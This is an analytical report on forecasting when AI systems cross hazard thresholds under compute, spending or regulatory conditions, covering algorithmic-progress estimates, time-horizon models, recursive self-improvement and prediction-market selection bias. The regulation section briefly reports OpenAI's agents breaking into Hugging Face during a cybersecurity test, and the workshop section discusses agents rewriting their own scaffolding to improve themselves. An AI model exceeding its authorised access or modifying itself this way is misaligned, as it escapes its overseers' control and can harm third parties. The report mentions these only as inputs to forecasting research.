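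Some forecasts take a company's spending plan as the condition. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* used OpenAI's plan to 2030 as the press reported it in September 2025. That plan was a forecast that OpenAI could revise at any time, so "if OpenAI follows its plan" is a usable condition only if the question specifies the version. Otherwise, a forecaster and a planner could read the same condition and assume very different budgets.

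### Why a fixed amount of compute is worth more each year

Suppose better algorithms and training data cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of g each year. The effective compute of a budget of C operations is then

$$C_{\text{effective}} = C \times g^{t}$$

Here t is the number of years elapsed. After two years, the same budget is worth 9 times as much if g is 3 and 256 times as much if g is 16.

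The date of a run therefore matters even within a single condition. Any run of 10^28 FLOP finished by the end of 2027 meets the condition in the example question earlier in this report. A run finished in December 2027 would be worth about 2.7 times as much as one finished in January 2027 if g is 3, and about 13 times as much if g is 16. A narrower window, such as the last three months of the year, would remove most of that difference.

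Estimates of g vary widely. For some years the standard figure was 3, from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues on pre-training between 2012 and 2023. A newer estimate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a study by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. They combined 38 benchmarks into one capability scale, placed 179 models on it, and fitted the relationship

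$$\text{capability} = k \ln(\text{compute}) + b$$

The term b stands for the quality of a model's algorithms and data. Ho and colleagues estimated k by comparing models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each family share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among models at the frontier of capability, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. This result depends heavily on k. Using the k from each Llama family separately gave a factor of 4 or 5 for two families and about 20 for the third.

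Frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year on the same scale, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues estimate that it would have risen by about 0.3 units a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5, if training compute had stayed the same. By the central estimate, growth in training compute accounts for less than half of progress, so a forecaster who conditions on compute still has to account for the rest when mapping compute to capability.

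The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) has the highest figures. For each of a series of scores on a general index of AI capability, the institute measured how quickly the least training compute used to reach that score fell. The median across scores was a factor of 16 a year, and a subjectively weighted average was nearly 60. The post's forecast for the coming year is about 20.

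| Estimate | Yearly gain (g) | Range | Worth of a fixed budget after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho's 2024 paper | 3× | 1.5–64× | 9× |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5× | 1.9–37× | 12× |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 1–50× | 36× |
| Epoch AI, author's best guess | 10× | 2–50× | 100× |
| MIRI, author's expectation | 20× | 2–200× | 400× |

The ranges are not strictly comparable. The first two are 95% intervals, the last two are 80% intervals, and Ho and colleagues' range is the spread across the Llama families.

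Part of the gap between 3 and 60 comes from measuring different things. MIRI measured catch-up, which is how quickly a capability becomes cheaper after someone has reached it. Later developers can distil the first model, copy its methods, or be encouraged by knowing that the goal is possible. Frontier progress, which is how much further the best developer can go on a constant budget, may be slower. Forecasting when a hazard threshold will first be crossed requires the frontier rate, while forecasting when smaller groups will be able to train a dangerous model requires the catch-up rate.

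Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, and the law requires a licence for runs above 10^26. If catch-up progress is 3× a year, it takes about 25 months before a run below the licensing limit can produce the same capability. At 16× it takes 10 months, and at 60× less than 7.

MIRI's estimates are fragile. The rates for individual scores ranged from about 2× to about 30,000× a year. In the discussion under *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, the full version of the post, one commenter argued that Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 were driving the result because their developers had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. The author removed both models and got 16× for the median and 44× for the weighted average. The commenter withdrew the claim but still preferred the median, which outliers affect less.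 The commenter also thought the method overstated progress, partly because developers increasingly tune models to benchmarks and reasoning models shift some of the compute from training to inference.

In September 2025, the model that reached a score of 65 with the least compute had used 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The commenter predicted that a year later it would take about 3 × 10^23, a 13-fold drop, and the author thought that quite likely. Much of their argument had been about whether the number should be called "algorithmic progress".

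These estimates come from years in which training compute was growing fast, and they may be too high for a scenario in which that growth stops. Epoch AI describes small experiments in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Some improvements help more at larger scale, so some apparent software progress may come from scaling up a few old ideas. If a treaty froze training compute, that part of the progress would stop too, and the capability attainable with a fixed amount of compute would rise more slowly than the table suggests.

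The evidence for this is thin, since the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP and the conclusions extend to 10^23. Epoch AI also notes that capabilities recently improved without much growth in training compute, and suspects that better data is the reason. A forecaster asked about a freeze should probably use a lower g than for continued growth, with a wide range around it.

### When nobody can check the condition

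Outsiders often do not know how much compute a closed model used, because developers seldom publish the figure. Epoch AI could say only that GPT-5 "likely" used less than GPT-4.5. MIRI left out closed models without a good compute estimate, including OpenAI's o1, which may have reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute.

Training compute has probably become harder for outsiders to estimate with the models of 2026. When post-training took about 1% of the compute, they could ignore it. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that the compute for reasoning training could grow tenfold every four months, and expected it soon to rival pre-training. Yet there is little public data on post-training compute. Epoch AI also predicted that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5, but scoring that prediction requires a credible figure for GPT-6 Astra.

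Secrecy can bias a conditional forecast as well as void it. In the earlier example, a developer crossed the threshold in 30 (50%) of the 60 futures with a very large training run. Suppose the question counts a run only if Epoch AI lists it, and Epoch AI can estimate compute in only 30 of those futures. If developers are more secretive about their most dangerous models, the threshold might be crossed in only 10 of the 30 listed futures. The correct answer to the question as written is then 33%, but a planner who wants to know how likely a crossing is given a very large run needs the 50% figure.

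Question writers can reduce the problem by conditioning on something that is documented. For example, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* reconstructed part of OpenAI's spending history from tax filings. A spending condition might read as follows.

> Suppose three reviewers, named in advance, find from accounts and press reports available on 30 June 2029 that OpenAI spent at least $50 billion (in 2025 dollars) on compute for training runs and experiments in calendar year 2028. Compute for serving customers does not count, and the reviewers spread the cost of purchased chips over four years. What is the probability that, by 31 December 2029, an OpenAI model meets the Critical definition of biological and chemical capability in version 2 of the company's Preparedness Framework? The same reviewers decide the outcome by majority vote. If they find lower spending, or cannot reach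 a finding, they leave the question unscored.

With this wording, nobody has to estimate the FLOP of a single secret model, but the forecaster has to judge how much computing a dollar will buy in 2028 and how OpenAI will divide its computing between experiments and final runs. A mistake about either becomes part of her mapping error.

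## Models that turn a compute path into a threshold date

To get a threshold date from a compute or spending condition, a forecaster needs a rule that converts growth in compute into growth in capability, and a definition of how much capability crosses the threshold. Published models mostly supply the conversion rule. The simplest model is in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, which Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker released in November 2025. It rests on a few explicit assumptions, and evidence from 2026 bears on most of them.

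### From compute to time horizon

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker measure capability by the time horizon, using data from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of mostly software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve of the model's success rate against human working time. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50%.

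Between 2019 and 2025 that length doubled about every seven months. OpenAI's compute for research and development, meaning training runs plus experiments, also grew at a roughly constant rate. The model starts from these two trends and an equation for the time horizon:

$$Y = F(A \times C)$$

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is the multiplier for better algorithms, so A × C is effective compute. F is an unknown function. A second equation describes how algorithms improve:

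$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

E is the compute that a developer uses for experiments. The exponent λ measures how much research speeds up as experiments increase, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve. Researchers don't appear in the equation because the paper assumes that the supply of experiments limits progress.

Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ/A^β. If algorithms improve slowly while experimental compute grows fast, the top of this fraction outruns the bottom and progress speeds up. If algorithms improve very quickly, the bottom catches up and progress slows. With g standing for a growth rate, progress settles where top and bottom grow equally fast:

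$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\, g_E$$

Settling takes only months when compute grows as fast as it has, so the paper ignores the delay. The growth rate of the horizon is then

$$g_Y = \gamma\,(g_C + g_A) = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g$$

γ is the percentage rise in the horizon from a 1% rise in effective compute. The last step assumes that training and experiments keep fixed shares of the developer's research compute, so both grow at the same rate g. Since g_Y and g were both roughly constant from 2019 to 2025, γ must have been roughly constant too. That makes F a power law, in which each doubling of effective compute multiplies the horizon by the same factor. If γ stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

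The paper puts γ at about 0.454 and takes λ/β to be about 0.95 at OpenAI. If algorithms did not change, ten times more training compute would multiply the horizon by 10^0.454, or 2.8. If experimental compute also grew tenfold, the resulting better algorithms would raise the total multiplier to 10^0.885, or 7.7.

Two steady trends over the same seven years can't show that one caused the other, and staff numbers and spending on data presumably rose too. The causal claim comes from the equations, so it needed a test in which compute varied and algorithms did not.

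### The test on Llama and Qwen

If F is a power law, plotting horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line for models that share a training recipe but differ in size, and the slope should be the same in different families. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker checked this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They inferred the Qwen horizons from benchmark scores and ran METR's own tasks on the Llama models, though less carefully than METR usually does.

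The paper used 30 data points spanning about four orders of magnitude of compute. It gave each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level, then fitted a single slope to all the data, which explained 90.6% of the remaining variation (R² of 0.906). The largest models fell somewhat below the line. One possible reason is that Meta trained its 8-, 70- and 405-billion-parameter models on the same text, so the larger ones had little data for their size. The paper therefore replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same training loss, which raised the R² to 0.949.

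Alternatively, extra compute may yield less as models grow. A curve that can bend fitted slightly better still, at 0.972, and it bent downwards. That isn't strong evidence, because a more flexible curve can't fit worse. But with the bent curve, a slowdown in compute delays a one-week horizon by seven years, compared with two years on the straight line. The paper treats its main results as a lower bound on the delay if returns diminish.

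The paper does not present the test as decisive. Both model families also date from 2024, before developers got large gains from reasoning training, so a slope estimated from them may not describe systems whose ability comes increasingly from post-training.

A separate check added researchers back into the equation for algorithms, assuming that labour makes up about two-thirds of the research input and that OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because staff grows much more slowly than compute, so it does little to offset the slowdown. This would not hold if AI systems did the research, because a developer can add AI researchers far faster than it can hire people.

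### What a slowdown does to the date

Suppose the best model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, and a planner wants to know when the best horizon will reach 167 hours, a month of full-time work. That requires 13.9-fold growth, or 3.8 doublings, which takes 15 months at four months per doubling. If compute growth halves today, each doubling takes eight months and the total is 30 months.

The delay is much smaller if the slowdown comes later. If compute growth halves a year from now, the horizon doubles three times in the first 12 months, and the remaining 0.8 of a doubling takes a little over six months. The model then arrives after 18 months, three months late. The same slowdown delays a more distant milestone by more. If the horizon at 80% success is now 2 hours, it needs 6.4 doublings to reach a month, which takes 26 months without a slowdown and 39 months with one.

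The paper projects the same pattern. If OpenAI follows its 2025 spending plan, under which compute growth slows after about 2028, a one-month horizon at 50% success arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% success it arrives seven years later than the trend implies. A slowdown that starts in 2028 would therefore do little to postpone a threshold expected in 2027.

### How steady the trend has been

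The model assumes that horizons grow at a constant rate. METR (2026) revised its measurements in January with a larger set of tasks. The doubling time was still 196 days over the whole series since 2019, but only 89 days since 2024. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements, so 89 days may be a little too short. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the current doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months.

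These estimates give very different answers to the 12-hour example.

| Doubling time | Months to a one-month horizon, compute growth continues | Months if compute growth halves now |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 11 | 22 |
| 4 months | 15 | 30 |
| 196 days | 24 | 49 |

The choice of doubling time affects the threshold date slightly more than whether compute growth halves, so a planner who fixes only the compute path removes the smaller of the two uncertainties.

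The faster trend is also hard to reconcile with the theory that horizon growth is proportional to compute growth. Under that theory, horizons could double twice as fast only if compute grew about twice as fast, and there is little sign of that in the training compute of the best models. The post-training improvement behind GPT-5 may be part of the explanation. A gain of that kind could run out, and the seven-month trend might then return. But if AI tools are speeding up research, the fast trend could continue or accelerate.

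The measuring scale may be uneven as well. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human working time. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes, then rose almost in a straight line. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although a power law implies that both tenfold increases require the same multiple of effective compute. The power law may still hold for tasks longer than half an hour, but a growth rate that includes the years when the best models were progressing through the 2-to-30-minute range will be too high for later years.

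Horizons have also become too long for METR's tests. METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its set of tasks as of August 2026, so it could not measure a one-month horizon. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's work with a wider range of tests, including much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker where success required judgment. METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

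The difference between the two kinds of task may be very large. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026 AI systems would have 50% horizons of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses internal figures from OpenAI and Google to reach nearly the opposite conclusion about everyday research. By his account, the length of the real tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Both claims could be true, in which case a forecast question that uses "a one-month horizon" as its outcome must specify the kind of task.

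### When AI speeds up AI research

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker say they rule out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve algorithms so fast that progress no longer depends on more compute. Their dates are therefore conditional on no such feedback taking hold, as well as on the compute path.

The best evidence on this comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR staff spent 11 weeks with access to Anthropic's internal data. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as "confident" that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR guesses that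 AI tools account for about 80% of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

This alone doesn't refute the compute model. METR's confident statement was about training compute, and in the model a jump in experimental compute would also raise the pace. The evidence for the speed-up is also weaker than the headline figure suggests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that the main estimate of 1.9 ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different analysis choices, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. The baseline period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion.

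Whitfill has since worked on the case that his earlier paper excluded. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, on which he is a co-author, ask when AI progress would accelerate without any growth in staff or compute. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI does more research, and the research produces better algorithms. Whether this loop sustains itself depends on the product of three quantities:

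$$\underbrace{1}_{\text{return to research}} \times \underbrace{x}_{\text{extra research effort per index point}} \times \underbrace{6.5}_{\text{index points from better algorithms}} > 1$$

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have tripled each year, so the return is 1. The figure of 6.5 comes from Epoch AI's capability index, on which a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 15 points. The loop sustains itself if x is above 0.15, meaning that a model one point better on the index makes research more than about 15% more productive.

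The paper has almost no direct evidence on x, but it gives a rough upper estimate. Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. The index had risen 16 points since early 2025, when similar tools gave no clear benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points puts x at 9% a point, compounded, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overstated the gain, but they expect x to rise as models improve.

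At 9% a point, the strength of the loop is about 0.56. If outside inputs improve algorithms by 1%, the resulting better AI adds another 0.56%, which adds 0.32%, and so on to a total of about 2.3%. As long as the strength is constant and below 1, halving the growth of staff and compute eventually halves progress too, so the proportionality in the 2025 paper holds with a larger multiplier. If the strength is above 1, the series has no finite sum, and a compute path no longer determines a date.

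The comparison of 9% with 15% depends heavily on the assumed growth rates. The highest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list is that algorithms improve tenfold a year. At that rate, if research effort still grew threefold, the return to research would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9% that the survey implies. But effort may now be growing much faster, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

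Cunningham and colleagues also describe ways for a loop to start and then stall. Suppose training depends on two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process comes to need no compute at all, total efficiency only doubles, because the other process needs as much as before. Experimental compute, data or human judgment could become a bottleneck in the same way. In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Tom Cunningham write that the least certain link is the effect of more capable AI on the rate of algorithmic progress. They don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

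### What other models hold fixed

Cotra's *Biological Anchors* starts by estimating the effective compute that an AGI requires, using comparisons such as the computation a human brain performs while growing up or the computation evolution needed to produce it. The forecast date is the year in which projected supply meets that requirement. The model assumes that algorithms improve at a rate that doesn't depend on AI capabilities, so AI never speeds up its own development. The date depends mainly on the required compute and this rate, which was the source of the model's largest known error.

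Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric framework, which Cunningham and colleagues credit as an early formal model of AI takeoff, keeps a compute requirement but adds feedback. As effective compute grows, AI can perform a larger share of the economy's cognitive tasks, which raises investment and speeds up research on chips and algorithms. The compute path is therefore partly an output of the model, and a forecaster who fixes it by assumption removes one of the feedbacks. The speed of takeoff depends largely on the gap between the effective compute needed to automate a fifth of cognitive tasks and the amount needed to automate all of them, with a wider gap making the transition more gradual.

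The AI Futures Project, known for the scenario *AI 2027*, also models feedback. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, reached when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model combines a path of compute and staff with an estimate of the effective compute needed to reach this milestone. The project first derived that estimate from METR's time horizons.

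In April, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had cut his estimate of the present doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and the horizon an Automated Coder needs at 80% success from three years to one. With a hypothetical starting horizon of 2 hours and a constant doubling time, the old figures put the milestone 64 months away. The new doubling time shortens that to 46 months, and adding the lower requirement shortens it to 40. The shorter doubling time therefore accounts for most of the change.

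By August the AI Futures Project had come to see this method as seriously weak, because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. It added two alternatives, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other, which it preferred, on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at those companies. The uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that current uplift was 2×, that uplift minus 1 doubled every 5 months, and that an Automated Coder corresponded to 20×. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

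| Change to Kokotajlo's figures | Months to an Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Automated Coder needs 32× | 25 |
| Present uplift is 1.3× | 30 |
| Excess doubles every 3.5 months | 15 |

Uncertainty about the target matters less now than it did with horizons. Present uplift is still hard to estimate, and Kokotajlo's own lower bound was 1.04×. His doubling time is based partly on Anthropic's staff surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25× to 4× in seven months.

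The three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason for somewhat more confidence. But all three use the same compute and labour paths, so an error in those paths would move all three dates together. Brendan Halstead, another of the project's forecasters, wrote that the input series were rough and dated from December. The model gave him a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, which he lowered to 60% to allow for what the model leaves out. All these dates assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

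| Model | Compute path | AI speeding up research | Assumptions that matter most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Projected from spending and prices | No | Compute that an AGI needs, rate of algorithmic progress |
| Davidson, 2023 | Partly determined by the model | Yes | Gap between partial and full automation |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, 2025 | Supplied by the user | No | Horizon growth per unit of compute growth, diminishing returns |
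| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Estimated in advance | Yes | Present coding uplift and its doubling time |

### From a software horizon to a hazard threshold

These four models forecast a time horizon, the automation of coding or research, or AGI. None gives a date for a biological or cyber threshold. A planner has to get from those outcomes to a threshold date herself, which is hardest in biology.

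METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and software can score them. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. OpenAI's High threshold in biology concerns how much a model helps a novice make a known threat. That depends on what the novice can do with the advice, including handling materials in a laboratory, and a model could give crucial help with one step without being able to complete the project alone. A longer software horizon is some evidence that a model can help a novice in this way, but no equation above converts a horizon into an amount of help.

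Cybersecurity is a closer match, because METR's task set includes cybersecurity tasks. Even so, 50% may be the wrong success rate to use. An attacker who can easily retry might need only a 10% success rate, since 22 independent attempts would then give a 90% chance of at least one success. That would put the threshold earlier than the 50% horizon suggests. But in METR's results for GPT-5, attempts were not independent. On tasks about as long as its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repetition helps only with the mixed group, and real defenders may notice the early failures.

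The link between a forecast and a threshold is most direct for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's Critical level includes progress at five times the 2024 pace, sustained for several months, and METR estimates Anthropic's pace at about twice a similar baseline. Even here, it is difficult to agree on whether a developer has crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts Anthropic's view that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Cotra, who now works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already met the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

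For the other thresholds, a forecaster can state her uncertainty about the time horizon each one requires. She could instead estimate the requirement from the horizons of models declared to have crossed a threshold, but she would have at most one crossing for each of OpenAI's levels, and OpenAI may have declared some of them early as a precaution. Suppose she thinks a cyber threshold is equally likely to need a 50% software horizon of a week, a month or a year of work. If the best model's horizon starts at 12 hours and doubles every four months, it reaches those lengths in 7, 15 and 30 months. If compute growth halves, it takes 14, 30 and 59 months. Her uncertainty about the requirement therefore spreads the waiting times over a factor of about four, while halving compute growth doubles each of them.

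## Regulation and pauses as conditions

Halving the growth of compute in a model changes one input and leaves the others alone. But real limits often follow alarming results, so a forecaster who learns that a government has limited compute also has evidence that such results have occurred.

Statisticians therefore distinguish P(T | A), the probability of a threshold crossing T given the adoption of policy A, from P(T | do(A)), the probability of a crossing if someone imposed the policy regardless of the circumstances. A legislator deciding how to vote needs P(T | do(A)), while a biodefence agency that can't influence the law and only wants to know what to expect if it passes needs P(T | A).

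### The 2023 workshop

In 2023 Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that had just called for a six-month pause in AI development, ran an early forecasting exercise on policy conditions. About 20 professional forecasters and specialists in AI or AI policy took part over two days. Aldred (2023) reports the median answers in *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop*, but warns against treating them as authoritative because only five or six people on average answered each question.

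At the time, some people worried that programs such as Auto-GPT, which call a language model repeatedly to carry out a task, might improve themselves by rewriting the software around the model. The participants put the probability of this at 90% if the United States did not restrict programs from calling their own models, and at 67% if it did. They gave the restrictions a 7% chance of adoption by 2027. The overall probability was therefore 0.07 × 67% + 0.93 × 90%, or about 88%. The policy had an apparent effect of 23 points, but because adoption was unlikely, the possibility of restrictions lowered the overall forecast by only about 2 points.

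Aldred suggests that anyone worried about self-improving agents could have a large impact by making the restrictions more likely. This assumes that the 23 points are the effect of the restrictions, and the workshop's other answers cast doubt on that. The participants gave a 5% chance to the United States adopting both the restrictions and export controls, which would make it illegal to open-source a model above a stated capability. In that case they put self-improvement at 60%. So out of every seven futures with the restrictions, five also have export controls. If x is the probability of self-improvement with the restrictions alone, then

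$$\frac{5 \times 60\% + 2x}{7} = 67\%, \qquad x \approx 85\%$$

On these numbers, the restrictions alone lower the probability by only about 5 points, and most of the gap comes from futures with both policies. The estimate is rough because rounding in the 7% and 5% could put x anywhere from below 80% to nearly 100%, and medians from small groups may not be consistent with each other. But a forecaster who conditions on one law will usually picture a government that passes others too.

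The participants also estimated a 30% chance that the US would limit training compute by 2025 if a moderate AI catastrophe happened first, and a 10% chance otherwise. They reasoned that such a "warning shot" could win support for proposals that politicians would normally reject. They defined a moderate catastrophe as a disaster, or several within 30 days, that led a head of state or senior minister of a permanent member of the UN Security Council to express concern publicly.

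The United States had not limited training compute by the end of 2025. This is consistent with the 10% forecast, but a single outcome is weak evidence for it. The 30% forecast is void unless some earlier incident counts as a moderate catastrophe, which is hard to settle because the definition depends on an official's reaction and sets no minimum for the damage.

Another of the workshop's forecasts put a 15% chance on reporting of large training runs being required by 2026. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report runs above 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The forecast was too low if the requirement only had to exist at some time before 2026, and about right if it had to be in force at the start of 2026.

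A better candidate for a warning shot came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. By the end of September the White House had reached a voluntary accord with six technology companies on internal controls and outside auditors. It does not include compute limits. The participants had given a 50% chance that three of the largest AI companies would jointly commit before 2027 to constrain development or deployment. Whether the accord qualifies depends on whether an audited internal control counts as a constraint.

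### A worked example

An example with the 30% and 10% shows how far P(T | A) can be from P(T | do(A)). The other numbers in it are invented. Suppose a warning shot has a probability of 0.2, and the government limits compute with probability 0.3 after one and 0.1 otherwise. After a warning shot, a developer crosses the threshold with probability 0.8 without limits and 0.6 with them. If there is no warning shot, those probabilities are 0.4 and 0.3. In 1,000 futures, the expected numbers of crossings would be as follows.

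| Kind of future | Futures | Crossings |
|---|---|---|
| Warning shot, limits adopted | 60 | 36 |
| Warning shot, no limits | 140 | 112 |
| No warning shot, limits adopted | 80 | 24 |
| No warning shot, no limits | 720 | 288 |

A developer crosses the threshold in 60 of the 140 futures with limits, or 43%, and in 400 of the 860 without them, or 47%. Imposing limits in all 1,000 futures would lead to 0.6 × 200 + 0.3 × 800 = 360 crossings, or 36%. Blocking them in all 1,000 would lead to 0.8 × 200 + 0.4 × 800 = 480, or 48%. Imposing limits therefore reduces the risk by 12 points, but a legislator who saw only the two conditional forecasts would think it reduces the risk by 4.

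Both calculations use the same probabilities of crossing and differ only in the weights. With w standing for whether a warning shot happened,

$$P(T \mid A) = \sum_w P(T \mid A, w)\,P(w \mid A)$$

$$P(T \mid do(A)) = \sum_w P(T \mid A, w)\,P(w)$$

Warning shots happen in 20% of all futures, 43% of those with limits and 16% of those without. The futures with limits were more dangerous to begin with, which hides most of the benefit of the limits. Comparing the two groups becomes more misleading the more readily the government responds to a warning shot.

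| Chance of limits after a warning shot | Crossing, given limits | Crossing, given no limits | Apparent effect | Effect of imposing limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36% | 48% | −12 points | −12 points |
| 30% | 43% | 47% | −4 points | −12 points |
| 60% | 48% | 44% | +4 points | −12 points |

In the last row the limits appear to increase the risk, although they work exactly as well as before.

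None of these conditional forecasts is a mistake. A biodefence agency that learned the government had adopted the limits would be right to expect a 43% chance of a crossing, but wrong to conclude that the limits had achieved little. Without the limits, the 140 futures in which the government adopted them would have had 0.8 × 60 + 0.4 × 80 = 80 crossings, or 57%, so the limits cut the risk by 14 percentage points in those futures.

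The adjustment is easy here because only warning shots affect both the policy and the danger. In reality, secret briefings, elections and international rivalry may also affect both, and a forecaster has to adjust for each one she can think of.

### Conditional prediction markets

Betting can also produce conditional probabilities. *Futarchy*, by the economist Robin Hanson, proposes a form of government based on this idea. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and a proposal would become law when betting market prices clearly implied that it would raise that measure. Each proposal needs an estimate of welfare if it passes and another if it fails. Traders can supply both through called-off bets, which are refunded if the condition doesn't occur.

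A market on a hazard threshold could sell a contract that pays $1 if a developer crosses the threshold by the deadline, with a refund if the government doesn't limit compute. In the worked example, this contract should trade at 43 cents, and a matching contract that is refunded if the government does limit compute should trade at 47 cents. Both prices would be accurate conditional probabilities, but the legislator would still see the same misleading 4-point difference.

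This is the objection that Dynomight (2022), in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, makes to using such markets for decisions. Dynomight, a pseudonymous blogger, took a real example from the war in Ukraine. A play-money market gave an 18% chance of a nuclear launch in combat in 2022 if NATO declared a no-fly zone. Other markets gave a 5% chance of a zone and a 6% chance of a launch overall. The missing figure follows from these:

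$$P(\text{launch} \mid \text{no zone}) = \frac{0.06 - 0.05 \times 0.18}{0.95} \approx 5.4\%$$

The prices thus implied that a launch was more than three times as likely with a no-fly zone. One explanation is that NATO and Russian aircraft would clash and the conflict would escalate. Another is that declaring the zone would reveal that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people had thought, and therefore more likely to take other dangerous steps. The prices don't distinguish between these explanations.

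Hanson calls the problem decision selection bias and has discussed it since 1999. In *Decision Selection Bias*, on Overcoming Bias, he argues that conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision-maker uses information that market prices don't reflect. His example is a board deciding whether to dismiss a chief executive. Traders know only the range of possible share prices with and without her, while the board knows the exact values and acts on them. In the worst case, the market favours keeping her when the traders' own information favours dismissing her. Hanson built the example to be as bad as possible and thinks the problem is rare overall.

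Selection bias is probably more common in conditional prediction markets on AI regulation than in others, because the people deciding often know things that traders don't. Companies see test results on unreleased models, and governments receive classified briefings.

Dynomight argues in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that promising to do whatever the market recommends, so that nobody's private knowledge affects the decision, does not remove the problem either. Suppose traders can bet on whether each of two coins will land heads, and the organiser will flip the coin with the higher price and refund bets on the other. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Coin A is the better choice, but a trader should pay more for B. If other people discover that B always lands heads, its price will rise, the organiser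 will flip it and she will win. If they discover that it always lands tails, its price will fall and she will get her money back.

Dynomight also offers a proof that no payout formula can fix this as long as the organiser cancels bets when the price ends below some level. A trader's winnings then don't depend on how the policy would have turned out in the cancelled cases. Two traders who disagree only about those cases will pay the same price, so the price can't be used to tell which of them is right.

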